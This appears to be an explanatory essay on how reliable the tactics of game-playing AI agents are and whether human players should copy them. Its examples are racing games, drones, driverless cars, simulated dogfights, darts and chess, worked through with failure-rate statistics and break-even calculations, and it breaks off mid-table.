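When GT Sophy had trained only against copies of itself, it was liable to run into humans who braked early. An opponent's mistake in racing can hurt both drivers, because the stewards may penalise the car that did the hitting, whereas in chess it can only help the other player.

Racing against copies also didn't give the agent some of the practice it needed. To overtake on a straight, a car can sit in another's slipstream, the pocket of air behind it where drag is lower, and then pull out. If every opponent in training keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. The researchers set up practice situations in which simple steering programs kept the opponents on chosen paths. A retired competitive driver helped them pick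 the situations.

Four GT Sophy cars raced four top Japanese drivers over three races in July 2021, with the last counting double. The humans won 86–70, although GT Sophy finished first in two races. Its cars received two penalties and a warning for collisions, and the humans received one penalty. The researchers then enlarged the network, adjusted the rewards and improved the mix of opponents. In the rematch on 21 October, GT Sophy won 104–52.

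GT Sophy still failed in traffic much more often than its record on an empty track would suggest. At Sarthe in October, its cars received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The GT Sophy car that started first hit a human's car in the first chicane, slid off and dropped to last place. It came back to win, so someone who saw only the final result could think the start had gone well.

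GT Sophy also judged poorly when to pass. It overtook at the first opportunity on a straight, even when this left the other car enough room to slipstream and pass it back. It attacked cars that were about to serve a penalty, when a human would have waited for them to slow down. Its short horizon may be partly responsible. The 100 solo laps support copying the agent's line through a corner, but they give little evidence about whether to copy its overtaking.

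### What drivers copied

Miyazono tried to copy some of GT Sophy's lines through corners after seeing that they were possible. Fraga said that human drivers tend to give up some speed entering a corner so that the car is well placed leaving it, whereas GT Sophy carried more speed in and still came out as fast or faster. He said drivers had not used this kind of line because "we never realized it".

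The only measured improvement is Gallo's. After the July event, his best time at Maggiore fell from 114.466 to 114.181 seconds, 0.068 seconds quicker than the GT Sophy lap that had beaten him. Among the players in the Maggiore records, he was the only time-trial participant who had seen the agent's lines there. He was also the only human whose best lap on any of the three tracks fell within the range of GT Sophy's 100 laps.

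Even so, this result comes from one driver on the track where the agent's advantage was smallest, and he might have gained as much from more practice without a ghost. Gallo said he always trains with someone else's ghost, and although he was not getting close to this one, "I was getting closer to my limits". He showed that a human could reach the agent's pace, but his best lap doesn't show how many attempts he needed or whether he could hold that pace for a race.

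Players now race against a newer version of the agent, 3.0, which was released in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on to Gran Turismo 7. Sony AI trained the commercial versions to suit players of all levels and to show more sportsmanship, and other researchers have found ways to adjust the agent's driving after training. The 100 laps from 2021 therefore don't show how often the current version fails. Anyone with the game can check by watching the agent take the same corner for a few dozen laps and counting how often it slides, leaves the track or loses a place.

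Sony AI reports that the camera-driven research agent of 2025 also did well in traffic, consistently finishing first against 19 opponents at Tokyo, Spa-Francorchamps and Le Mans, even from the back of the grid. According to *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, only the agent's critic had exact positions for the whole field, and only during training. At Tokyo the agent outperformed the original GT Sophy, which received each opponent's position as a single point and so could not tell which way the opponent's car was facing. A camera image shows this, which helps in judging whether a gap is about to close. Some of GT Sophy's misjudgements in traffic may therefore have come from lacking this information, and a human driver who can see it need not copy the same caution or aggression.

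### Records that hide the failures

In Trackmania, a racing game in which players compete for the fastest time on short stunt tracks, a driver can restart after every mistake and submit only the best run. A tactic that works once in 1,000 attempts can still set a record, so a record shows that a tactic can work but gives very little evidence of how reliable it is.

Linesight, an open-source project that trains an agent for Trackmania Nations Forever by reinforcement learning, beat ten of twelve prestigious world records in the game's official campaign. The project classes all its runs as tool-assisted, meaning that software helps to drive or control the game, and tells users never to submit them to the official leaderboards. Each record-beating time is the agent's best run on that track, so it doesn't show how often the agent can match it, which might be on every second attempt or on one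 in ten thousand.

For a record attempt, the YouTuber Yosh trained an agent on one Trackmania track, A01, over thousands of simulated runs. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania's untouchable record* reports that it eventually finished in 23.75 seconds, four hundredths faster than the human record. Yosh then added a helper that set the car to the best drifting angle, which the agent could not hold by itself with 20 inputs a second. With the helper, the agent got down to 23.72 seconds, but it beat the human record only about half the time.

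Yosh's final time of 23.64 seconds depended even less on reliable driving. He had the agent practise each section of the track separately, kept the best pieces and used a brute-force search to test oddities that the agent had not found. The search found a slightly misaligned seam in the road that can bounce the car into a downhill jump early and at high speed. A person chasing a record with unlimited restarts might reasonably try to hit that seam. But in a race with no restarts, even the version that succeeded half the time would be a poor one to copy. If each lap of a ten-lap race depended on a run with those odds, all ten laps would succeed in about one race in 1,000.

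### Drones that really crash

Swift, the drone from the University of Zurich, trained in a simulator and then raced three human champions in real flight. In training, it earned reward for progress towards the next gate, for keeping that gate in the camera's view and for smooth control. A crash took away 5 points and ended the episode, so Swift could earn no further reward in it.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that Swift won 15 of its 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. Eight of its ten defeats followed a collision, four with the opponent's drone and four with a gate. In the other two, Swift was slower than its opponent.

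Its lap times did not show this. Over the week at the track, they were faster on average than the pilots' and varied less. But a drone that hits a gate and falls records no lap time, so a table of completed laps can show steady times even when the drone crashes often. A better warning sign is the distance between the drone and the gate's frame as the drone flies through, which Kaufmann and colleagues measured in simulation. Flying closer to the frame can save time but makes a collision more likely.

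Crashes were also worse for Swift than for its human opponents, who could hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked. Swift had never trained to recover. A pilot who copies one of its tight turns may therefore be more likely than Swift to recover from a mistake, but also more likely to make one.

In April 2025 the contest moved to an indoor event in Abu Dhabi that the researchers did not run and where the rules banned outside tracking systems. MonoRace, the winning drone from Delft University of Technology, had to complete two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. The paper *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes six policies trained for the drone, each named after its fastest real time in whole seconds. The faster policies were less reliable. M23, the most reliable, succeeded on 88.4 percent of its 43 flights, and most of its mishaps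 came from hardware or development problems. M17, which won the time trial, succeeded on five of its seven flights.

The team used its fastest policies for the knockout races against humans. M17 won the quarter-final in 17.18 seconds, and M16 won the semi-final in 16.59. In the final, neither M16 nor its human opponent recorded a time, although the drone took the title. In the other knockout races, the humans who finished took between 19.71 and 24.07 seconds, so M23 would have been too slow to count on winning. The researchers accepted more crashes in exchange for more speed, and they might have chosen differently under another tournament format.

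Both of M17's failures began when hard turns overloaded its accelerometer, the sensor that measures changes in speed, which made the drone misjudge where it was and crash. A human who flies by video has no such sensor to overload, so these failures are weak evidence of whether a human could fly the same turns. After the team programmed the drone to fall back on calculated accelerations, M17 completed all three of its remaining flights.

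Three successes are weak evidence, though. The last column of the table gives the failure rate at which a record at least this good would occur only 5 percent of the time, assuming independent attempts. The true rate is probably lower.

| Agent and kind of failure | Attempts | Failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy, lap at Seaside slower than the human record | 100 | 0 | 3% |
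| M23, failed flight | 43 | 5 | 23% |
| Swift, race lost by hitting a gate | 25 | 4 | 33% |
| M17 after the sensor fix, failed flight | 3 | 0 | 63% |
| M17 overall, failed flight | 7 | 2 | 66% |

If an agent has not failed in more than a dozen or so attempts, its failure rate is probably below about 3 divided by the number of attempts. Someone who has watched it take a corner cleanly 30 times can therefore say only that it probably fails less than one time in ten.

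Simulated attempts are easier to run, but they can predict a line's speed accurately and still misjudge its danger. Bahnam and colleagues flew each policy 100 times in their simulator while varying the drone's properties by up to 30 percent, and about 90 percent of the flights succeeded. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates were less reliable because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. *On Your Own* (2025), another paper on racing drones without outside sensors, still lists reliable estimates of position and motion at extreme speeds as an open problem.

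### Full-sized cars at Imola

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) races identical full-sized single-seaters without drivers, and each team supplies its own software. The league calls any such program an agent, however the team produced it, so the agents were not necessarily trained with reinforcement learning. The races still show what happens to fast driving software when a failure stops a real car.

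On 5 September 2026 five of these cars raced over 12 laps at Imola in Italy, a narrow, hilly circuit with few places to overtake. According to *A2RL takes autonomous racing to the next level at Imola* (Wilde, 2026), the teams had two months to prepare and only about ten days of testing on the track. TUM, the champion of the previous two years, had a technical problem on the formation lap and returned to the pits before the start. Unimore set the fastest lap, 1 minute 40 seconds, and was leading when a technical problem stopped its car. *A2RL holds Europe's first multi-car autonomous race at Imola* (Awan, 2026) reports that PoliMOVE, less than a second behind, hit Unimore's car from behind, which put both out of the race. Kinetiz took the lead and won by almost 11 seconds.

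Three of the five cars had serious problems, including the one with the fastest lap and the one with the highest top speed. The collision resembles the problem that GT Sophy had behind humans who braked early. Running within a second of another car is fine while that car behaves as expected, but leaves very little time to react if it suddenly slows. A young driver who studied PoliMOVE's lap up to the collision would have seen fast, close racing and no sign of a mistake.

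These cars are also still slower than good human drivers. In a demonstration in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, the former Formula One driver Daniil Kvyat started behind TUM's car and chased it for ten laps. Autosport reports that the driverless car finished less than a second ahead, but Kvyat had the quicker lap by 1.5 seconds, according to Khaleej Times' *Human vs AI at Yas Marina* (2025). In September 2026, Maher's *AI racing explained as 'robot' cars close in on F1 driver pace* described the league's cars as "just a few seconds off human pace". A few seconds a lap is a wide gap in motor racing, so a professional has little reason to copy the cars' lines for speed.

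Learners might still benefit from studying the driverless cars. Raffaele Giammaria, who directs the Italian motorsport federation's racing school, wants to examine how the cars approach each corner and use the throttle and brakes, and to teach this to young drivers. *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut* (Al Zaabi, 2026) reports that the school's research department has begun looking into it. The recordings from Imola would be most useful to the school if they included the laps that went wrong. Instructors could then see whether a car that brakes late for a corner gets round every time, and how far it can stray from its usual line before it has to slow down.

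## Calculating whether a tactic pays at a human error rate

A driver can't decide whether to copy an agent's tactic from the agent's failure rate alone. They also need to estimate their own success rate and compare it with the lowest rate at which the tactic is worth using.

Let p be the chance that the tactic works, g the gain when it works and L the loss when it fails, both relative to the safe alternative. The average result of an attempt is then

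p × g − (1 − p) × L

which is zero when

p = L / (L + g)

The break-even success rate is the loss from a failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a success. If a bold line through a corner saves 0.2 seconds when it works and loses 10 seconds when it fails, the driver has to succeed in 10/10.2, or about 98 percent, of attempts to break even. One failure cancels the gain from 50 successes. Emily Jones, who thought she could manage GT Sophy's skid one time in a hundred, would benefit on average only if a success gained her more than 99 times what a failure lost.

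The safer, ordinary line can go wrong too. If the driver makes a 10-second mistake on it once in 200 laps, it loses an average of 0.05 seconds a lap, and the bold line only has to work 97.5 percent of the time to break even.

A driver who succeeds on 98 percent of laps gains almost nothing on average, but individual races usually end several seconds better or worse than that. As in the earlier track-limits example, the driver has a 67 percent chance of making no mistakes in 20 laps and finishing 4 seconds ahead. They have a 27 percent chance of making exactly one mistake, which leaves them about 6 seconds behind, and a 6 percent chance of making more than one and losing more time. Someone who tried the tactic in three races would have about a 30 percent chance of never seeing it fail.

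The break-even rate also determines how precise a driver has to be. In the hypothetical corner with 10 centimetres to spare on either side, a failure lost 4 seconds, so the break-even rate was about 95 percent. A driver whose errors follow a bell curve reaches that rate with a standard deviation of 5.0 centimetres. If a failure lost 10 seconds, the standard deviation would have to fall to 4.3 centimetres, and if it lost 100 seconds, to 3.2. Losing 25 times as much time therefore requires errors only about a third smaller, because large errors are so rare under a bell curve. Real drivers also have lapses of attention, which a bell curve doesn't include, so in the 100-second case they would probably need a standard deviation below 3.2 centimetres.

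### When one success is enough

In a time trial, as in Trackmania, a failed attempt wastes only the time it took. A move that works one time in a hundred has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about a 95 percent chance in 300. If only the best lap counts, that may be good enough. In a race, the same move fails 99 times out of 100, and the driver can't discard the failed attempts.

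The 63 percent figure holds only if the rest of the lap is fast enough whenever the move works. If only one lap in five is otherwise fast enough, the chance of a useful success in 100 attempts drops to 18 percent.

Qualifying sessions fall in between. A driver with three laps can set a safe time on the first and try a risky line on the other two. If the line works 40 percent of the time, the driver has a 64 percent chance of making it work at least once, and the safe time still stands if both attempts fail.

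### Variance when ahead or behind

Suppose a player can choose between two ways of playing the rest of a match, and the results of each follow a bell curve. The safe one has an average result of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The bold one has a worse average, −0.5, but a standard deviation of 3. The better choice depends on the result the player needs.

| Result needed | Chance with the safe option | Chance with the bold option |
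|---|---|---|
| −1 (ahead) | 84% | 57% |
| 0 (level) | 50% | 43% |
| +1 (behind) | 16% | 31% |
| +2 (far behind) | 2% | 20% |

When the player needs +0.25, the two options are equally good, and each succeeds about 40 percent of the time. A player who needs more than that should take the bold option, despite its lower average.

An agent rewarded only for winning, such as AlphaZero, may play risky moves when it is behind, so a player should check whether the agent was losing before copying one.

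A professional darts player could raise the chance of winning a match by about 2 to 3 percent by taking the opponent's score into account, according to an earlier calculation that Haugh and Wang (2023) cite in their paper *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players*.

### Darts and the best target

One common darts tactic suits only precise players. A dartboard has 20 wedges, numbered 1 to 20, each with a narrow inner ring that triples its score and an outer ring that doubles it. Triple 20 is worth 60, more than anything else on the board, including the 50-point bullseye in the centre. Most players aim for triple 20, but *A Statistician Plays Darts* (Tibshirani, Price and Taylor, 2011) showed that many of them should aim elsewhere.

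On a dartboard, the wedges beside the 20 are worth 1 and 5, while those beside the 19 are worth 3 and 7. Suppose 5 percent of a player's darts hit the intended triple, 40 percent hit the single part of the same wedge, and the remaining 55 percent are split equally between the single parts of the two neighbouring wedges. The player then averages 12.65 points a dart when aiming at triple 20 and 13.2 when aiming at triple 19.

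Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024) repeated the calculation in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)* and got the same result for players whose errors are equally large in every direction.

| Standard deviation of the throw | Best place to aim |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.6 cm | Triple 20 |
| Just above 1.6 cm | Triple 19 |
| Larger | Further round, past the 7 and 16, and closer to the centre |
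| About 6 cm | Near the bullseye, though the exact spot hardly matters |

In darts, the best target moves from the top of the board to the bottom when the standard deviation of a player's throws reaches 1.6 centimetres, so two players of nearly equal skill can need to aim at opposite ends of it. A player at that threshold lands roughly half their darts within about 1.8 centimetres of where they aim. Players who adjust their aim to their accuracy score up to 7.5 points more with every three darts than if they always aimed at triple 20. At a standard deviation of 6 centimetres, aiming at triple 20 averages about 10 points a dart, while darts landing at random points on the board would average 12.8.

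The best target also depends on the direction of the errors. If a player's sideways errors are twice as large as the vertical ones, triple 20 stops being the best target once the vertical standard deviation exceeds 0.9 centimetres. If the vertical errors are twice as large, it remains best until the sideways standard deviation reaches 1.8 centimetres. Triple 20 is at the top of the board, so a dart that goes too high or low often still lands in the 20 wedge, but one that drifts sideways lands in the 1 or the 5.

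Even the best darts players usually miss triple 20. Haugh and Wang studied 117,600 attempts by the top 16 professionals of 2019, who hit it 41.2 percent of the time. Missing does them little harm because most of a professional's misses still score 20. Errors do far more harm at a corner next to a wall, so the same success rate would be disastrous there.

### Estimating a player's error from results

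Darts players can estimate their accuracy without measuring where each dart lands. Tibshirani and colleagues ask a player to throw about 50 darts at the bullseye and enter only the scores. Their program starts with a guess at the standard deviation of the player's throws, uses it to work out where each dart probably landed, and calculates a new standard deviation from those positions. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate barely changes.

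A rougher estimate needs only the share of darts that hit the bull, which here includes the 25-point ring around the bullseye and has a radius of 15.9 millimetres. If errors follow the same bell curve in every direction, the standard deviation σ is

σ = 15.9 mm / √(−2 ln(1 − share that hit))

Tibshirani's software documentation, *simpleEM*, lists the scores of 100 of his own throws at the centre, 14 of which hit the bull. That hit rate implies a standard deviation of about 2.9 centimetres. With only 100 throws, the true figure could plausibly be from about 2.3 to 3.8 centimetres, but that whole range is above 1.6 centimetres, so he should not aim at triple 20.

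A driver can do something similar in a simulator that records the car's position. They choose a line with plenty of room, drive it 50 times and measure how far the car strays from it at the critical point. If the standard deviation is 5 centimetres, a line with 10 centimetres to spare should work about 95 percent of the time. At that rate, the line would barely be worth using if a failure lost 4 seconds, and would not be worth using if it lost 10. But after 50 laps the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 4.2 and 6.2 centimetres, which corresponds to success rates from 98 down to 89 percent, so the driver needs more laps before deciding.

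The method also assumes that the driver is equally accurate on both lines. Haugh and Wang found that professional darts players' accuracy varies by target. They hit doubles slightly less often than triple 20, even though the double areas are about 50 percent larger. Players' success rates at double 20, the most popular double, ranged from 27 to 47 percent. The first dart of a turn is also generally less accurate than the next two, probably because the player has to readjust. A driver who practises one corner repeatedly may likewise overestimate how well they will take it on the first lap of a race.

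Estimating someone else's accuracy is harder, because an observer doesn't know what they were aiming at. A dart in the 7 could be a poor throw at triple 19 or a good throw at a badly chosen target. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) describes a program that uses 1,000 hypothetical players, each with a particular accuracy and tendency to choose good targets. After every observed throw, the program calculates how likely each player would have been to produce it, allowing for all the targets that player might have chosen. It periodically replaces unlikely players with slightly altered copies of likely ones. The estimate is the average of the remaining players, and the alterations let it track a person who is improving or getting tired.

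After 100 throws in simulated darts, this method estimated the shape of a player's errors much better than an earlier one that assumed equal errors in every direction. But when a player's accuracy changed gradually, its estimates got steadily worse towards the end. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald also applied both methods to baseball pitchers. The older method estimated that 54 percent of Jacob deGrom's fastballs aimed at the middle of the strike zone would land inside the zone, and the newer one estimated 98 percent. Nobody knows deGrom's true accuracy, so we can't tell which estimate is closer. A coach with footage of a player would often do better to ask what the player was trying to do.

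### Losses that cannot be averaged away

The break-even formula assumes that a player can keep playing after a failure. Suppose a driver earns 10 points in each of 20 races with a safe style. A bold style earns 11 points, but in each race it has a 2 percent chance of a crash that scores nothing and ends the season. The bold style averages 10.78 points in a single race, which is better than the safe style. Over the whole season, however, it averages only 179 points, compared with 200 for the safe style, because a crash also loses the points from every later race.

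The bold style is worthwhile only when the driver expects fewer than 39 points from the remaining races, which in this example means the last four. The same reasoning applies to a knockout tournament, where elimination in the first round is worse than elimination in the final, and to a team that cannot replace a wrecked car.

Injury and death have no obvious equivalent in seconds or points, so a driver can set a limit on the risk instead. A driver who will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury in a season, and who would use a tactic 300 times in that season, can accept at most a 1 in 3 million chance per attempt. Showing by trial alone that the tactic is that safe would take about 9 million attempts without a serious injury, so the driver has to rely on run-off areas, barriers and a wide margin for error.

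Drivers also fail while practicing a tactic. If a driver's success rate on the 10-second corner rises steadily from 50 to 99 percent over 200 attempts, the driver will fail about 51 times along the way. At 99 percent, the line gains an average of about 0.1 seconds per attempt, or 29 seconds over 300 attempts in a season. That gain may justify 51 restarts in a simulator, but it would not justify 51 crashes in a real car.

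Checking the result takes practice too. To be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 2 percent, the driver needs about 150 attempts in a row without a failure. Even a driver whose true success rate is 99 percent has only a 22 percent chance of succeeding in each of the first 150 attempts.

### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

In August 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest between agents flying simulated F-16 fighters. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger in all five of their simulated duels.

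The agent flew straight at its opponent while firing its gun and turned away at the last moment, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a US news organisation. It sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. In training, pilots are normally not allowed to come within 500 feet of each other or face each other directly. The limit prevents accidents and reflects a danger in combat, where a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

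The contest's scoring favoured close attacks. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built the runner-up for Lockheed Martin, give the rule. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

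Damage accumulated five times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,500. When two aircraft fly straight at each other at constant speed and stay on target, nearly a quarter of the possible damage comes between 800 and 500 feet. Lockheed's agent tended to break off its attack at about 800 feet to set up a better position for the next pass, while Heron's kept going. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two jets cross the scoring zone in 1.4 seconds, which leaves a human pilot very little time to correct their aim.

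Heron's agent beat Lockheed's in the final by 16 kills to 4. Pope and colleagues write that Lockheed's agent was usually destroyed in the first exchange, but that Heron's usually had only a little health left at the end. When Lockheed's agent survived that exchange, it generally gained the advantage. A narrow win counted as much as an easy one, so Heron's agent was not penalized for finishing almost destroyed, but a pilot in an aircraft with that much damage might not get home.

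Five wins out of five are weak evidence that Heron's agent is reliable, since its true loss rate could plausibly be as high as 45 percent. Its record against other agents is more informative: the Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 deaths, so the agent lost about 7 percent of the fights that ended in a kill. That is an excellent record in a simulator that provides a new aircraft each time, but a pilot with the same odds would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving ten such fights.

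The agent also had perfect knowledge of both aircraft, which pilots lack. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), written by the team that ran the contest at Johns Hopkins University, describes this as unrealistic. Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, made the same objection, though he called the agent's aim "superhuman" (Aviation Today, 2020). Banger lasted longer in the fifth duel by turning sharply out of the plane of the attack, but he still lost. His result suggests that pilots might gain more from learning to survive the agent's first pass than from learning to copy it.

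DARPA's next programme put agents into a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. Test flights began in late 2022, and the agents fought human pilots in other F-16s in 2023. Before these flights, the developers had to add limits missing from the simulations, including rules against overloading the airframe (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the build-up and never had to take over from the agent.

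The teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights at Edwards Air Force Base, according to the base. They began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet. That is four times the usual training minimum and 20 times the distance of the closest simulated passes. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that, according to DARPA, the agents broke none of the training rules.

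The Air Force has kept the results of those dogfights classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 2020 agent's advantage remained under the new limits. A pilot looking for tactics to copy would learn more from the later flights, in which the agent had to follow the same safety rules as its opponent.

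## Checking in chess whether a player can follow the move up

Chess players almost never fail to make the move they have decided on, so the danger in copying an agent's move is in the follow-up. A player can copy a sacrifice, reach a position that the computer evaluates as winning, and still lose ten moves later.

### What an engine evaluation assumes

Players usually check a surprising move with an engine, a program that searches ahead and gives each position a score. The score is measured in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and a positive score means that White is better. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the engine tries its own moves, then the opponent's replies, then its answers to those replies, and scores the resulting positions. At each turn, it selects the highest-scoring move for White and the lowest-scoring move for Black. The score therefore applies to a game in which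 both sides keep playing the best moves the engine can find.

Suppose a knight sacrifice leads to a position where one move keeps an advantage of 150 centipawns and every other move loses, while a quieter move leads to a position where ten moves each keep an advantage of 80 centipawns. The engine ranks the sacrifice higher, and its two evaluations would be the same whether the one good move was an obvious recapture or a retreat that hardly any human would consider.

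The expected result for a given evaluation also depends on who is playing. Stockfish's developers scale the evaluation so that an advantage of one pawn gives a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong copy of Stockfish. Nearly all the other games are draws, so the average score is about 75 percent if a draw counts as half a win. The chess site Lichess converts the same evaluation to about 59 percent, using a formula that a user quotes in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* According to Kenneth Regan's seminar slides at the University at Buffalo, how steeply the expected score rises with the evaluation depends on the players' rating.

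An advantage can be worth at least as much in weaker play, because the opponent makes mistakes too. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) looked at players who were at least one pawn ahead after 20 moves by each side. They won about 71 percent of the human games but only 59 percent of the games between engines.

Positions that a chess engine rates as equal can still favour one side when people play them. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish rates as equal to within 10 centipawns, and which occurred 16.1 million times in a sample of Lichess games from October 2025. After allowing for the players' ratings, Park found that results typically leaned about two percentage points towards one side, and that the same positions leaned the same way in separate groups of players. In 71 positions the lean was at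 least five points, about what a 50-point rating advantage would produce. Players on the worse side of these positions took about 67 percent longer to move than players on the better side. Park could not determine whether the worse side is harder to play or whether players on the better side have more often studied the opening.

### The chance of finding the next moves

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, proposed a way to estimate how hard a line of play is to follow. It uses the gap, which is how many centipawns the best move is worth above the second-best, and the player's resolution d, roughly the smallest gap that the player can detect. The chance of choosing the better of the two moves is

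p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / d))

If the moves are equally good, the player is equally likely to choose either. If the gap between them equals d, the player finds the better move 73 percent of the time. Barthelemy sets d at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. Suppose an engine's move requires four more good moves from the player, each with a gap of 50 centipawns.

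| | Expert | Intermediate | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution d | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of finding each move | 99% | 73% | 62% |
| Chance of finding all four | 97% | 29% | 15% |

We can compare these chances with the break-even chance, using the formula from the previous section. Suppose the safe alternative scores 0.6 on average, while the engine's move scores 0.9 if the player finds all four follow-up moves and 0.2 otherwise. Compared with the safe alternative, a success gains 0.3 and a failure loses 0.4, so the player has to succeed 57 percent of the time to break even. On these figures, the expert should play the engine's move and the other two players should not.

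Barthelemy combines the same chances into a measure of difficulty called entropy:

S = the sum of log₂(1 + exp(−gap / d)) over the next eight half-moves

A half-move is one move by one side. The sum includes the opponent's moves because a player calculating ahead has to foresee them. A forced move adds almost nothing to S, and a choice between two equally good moves adds one bit, so S can range from 0 to 8. Barthelemy counts S as high above four bits, which correspond to 16 equally likely paths. If every gap were 50 centipawns, S would be about 0.1 for the expert, 3.6 for the intermediate player and 5.5 for the beginner.

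Barthelemy calculated S for about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship in Samarkand. In about 64 percent of them, neither side was a full pawn ahead. Average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game with the beginner's resolution, but with the expert's it began around 4, was low from about move 10 to move 50 and then rose again. High values for experts occurred mostly in nearly equal positions, whereas for the other two groups they were common even when one side was four pawns ahead. Barthelemy concluded that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people because the moves behind them are too hard to find.

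However, no beginners played in these games. Barthelemy analysed the same elite games three times, using different values of d roughly estimated from another study. The differences between the groups therefore come from the chosen values, not from data on how beginners play. A later paper, *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025), applied the measure to a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. Barthelemy calls any choice of d "somewhat arbitrary" and says that the measure is not meant to model human limits. The paper does offer some evidence that the measure captures something real, since people took longer over their moves when S was higher.

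### When a mistake costs most

For a player worried about risk, a more serious flaw is that entropy is highest when the two best moves are equally good and it doesn't matter which one the player chooses. An expert may have high entropy in a balanced position simply because there are several good moves.

Barthelemy's formula can also give the expected loss, although the following derivation is not in either paper. The player chooses the second-best move with probability 1 − p, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(gap / d)), and then loses the gap. On average, each move therefore costs

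expected loss = gap / (1 + exp(gap / d))

The expected loss is zero when the gap is zero, because a mistake loses nothing. It is also small when the gap is very large, because the formula predicts that the player will almost never go wrong. If x is gap / d, the expected loss is d × x / (1 + eˣ). Setting the derivative to zero gives eˣ(x − 1) = 1, so x ≈ 1.28. The expected loss is therefore greatest when the gap is about 1.28d, where the player errs about 22 percent of the time and loses an average of 0.28d.

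For a beginner with a resolution of 100 centipawns, the two measures compare as follows.

| Gap (centipawns) | Entropy (bits) | Chance of error | Average loss (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 0 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 38% | 19 |
| 128 | 0.35 | 22% | 28 |
| 300 | 0.07 | 5% | 14 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.7% | 3 |

By this calculation, players can expect to lose the most when the better move is ahead by slightly more than they can reliably see. That gap is about 13 centipawns for an expert, 64 for an intermediate player and 128 for a beginner. Even at a gap of 13, the expert loses only about 3 centipawns a move, and would almost never miss a gap of 128.

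Two lines with similar average losses can still carry very different risks of a large loss. Suppose a beginner must choose between two lines that each require four more good moves. Every gap is 50 centipawns in the first line and 300 in the second. Counting only the beginner's own moves, the first has an entropy of 2.7 bits and the second 0.3, so the second looks far easier. If the losses add up, the average losses are 76 and 57 centipawns. But even four mistakes in the first line lose only two pawns, while the second carries an 18 percent chance of losing at least three. Someone who needs only a draw might well choose the first line despite its higher entropy.

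### Large gaps that people miss

The formula also assumes that people easily notice when one move is much better than the rest, but they often don't. A blog post on Lichess describes a puzzle in which White is down a bishop or knight, and the only winning move is a quiet bishop move that threatens mate. White can also capture a knight that blocks a passed pawn, which looks natural but doesn't win.

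That puzzle is rated 2955. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) explains that Lichess rates a puzzle as though it were an opponent that wins whenever the solver fails. Under the standard Elo formula, which approximates the site's own system, a player rated 2000 would solve it about once in 245 attempts. *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (Miłosz and Kapusta, 2024) reports that 4.2 million Lichess puzzles have an average rating of 1516 and a standard deviation of 543. By the same formula, a player rated 1516 would solve about 96 percent of puzzles one standard deviation below the average but only 4 percent of those one standard deviation above it. The solution to a puzzle is normally far better than the alternatives, so the size of the gap between them cannot explain most of this range in difficulty.

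Endgames provide stronger evidence, because computers have solved every position with six pieces or fewer. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used these solutions to check 24.6 million decisions by amateurs online and 880,000 by top tournament players. It counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The share of legal moves that were blunders mattered most to whether a player blundered. Even players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90 percent of the legal moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30 percent were.

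Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the error rates fairly well. If b is the share of legal moves that are blunders, then

error rate = b / (c − (c − 1)b)

where c is how many times likelier the player is to pick any given sound move than any given blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs, who were playing three-minute games, and about 100 for the tournament players.

| Sound moves out of ten | Amateur's error rate | Tournament player's error rate |
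|---|---|---|
| Seven | 3% | 0.4% |
| One | 38% | 8% |

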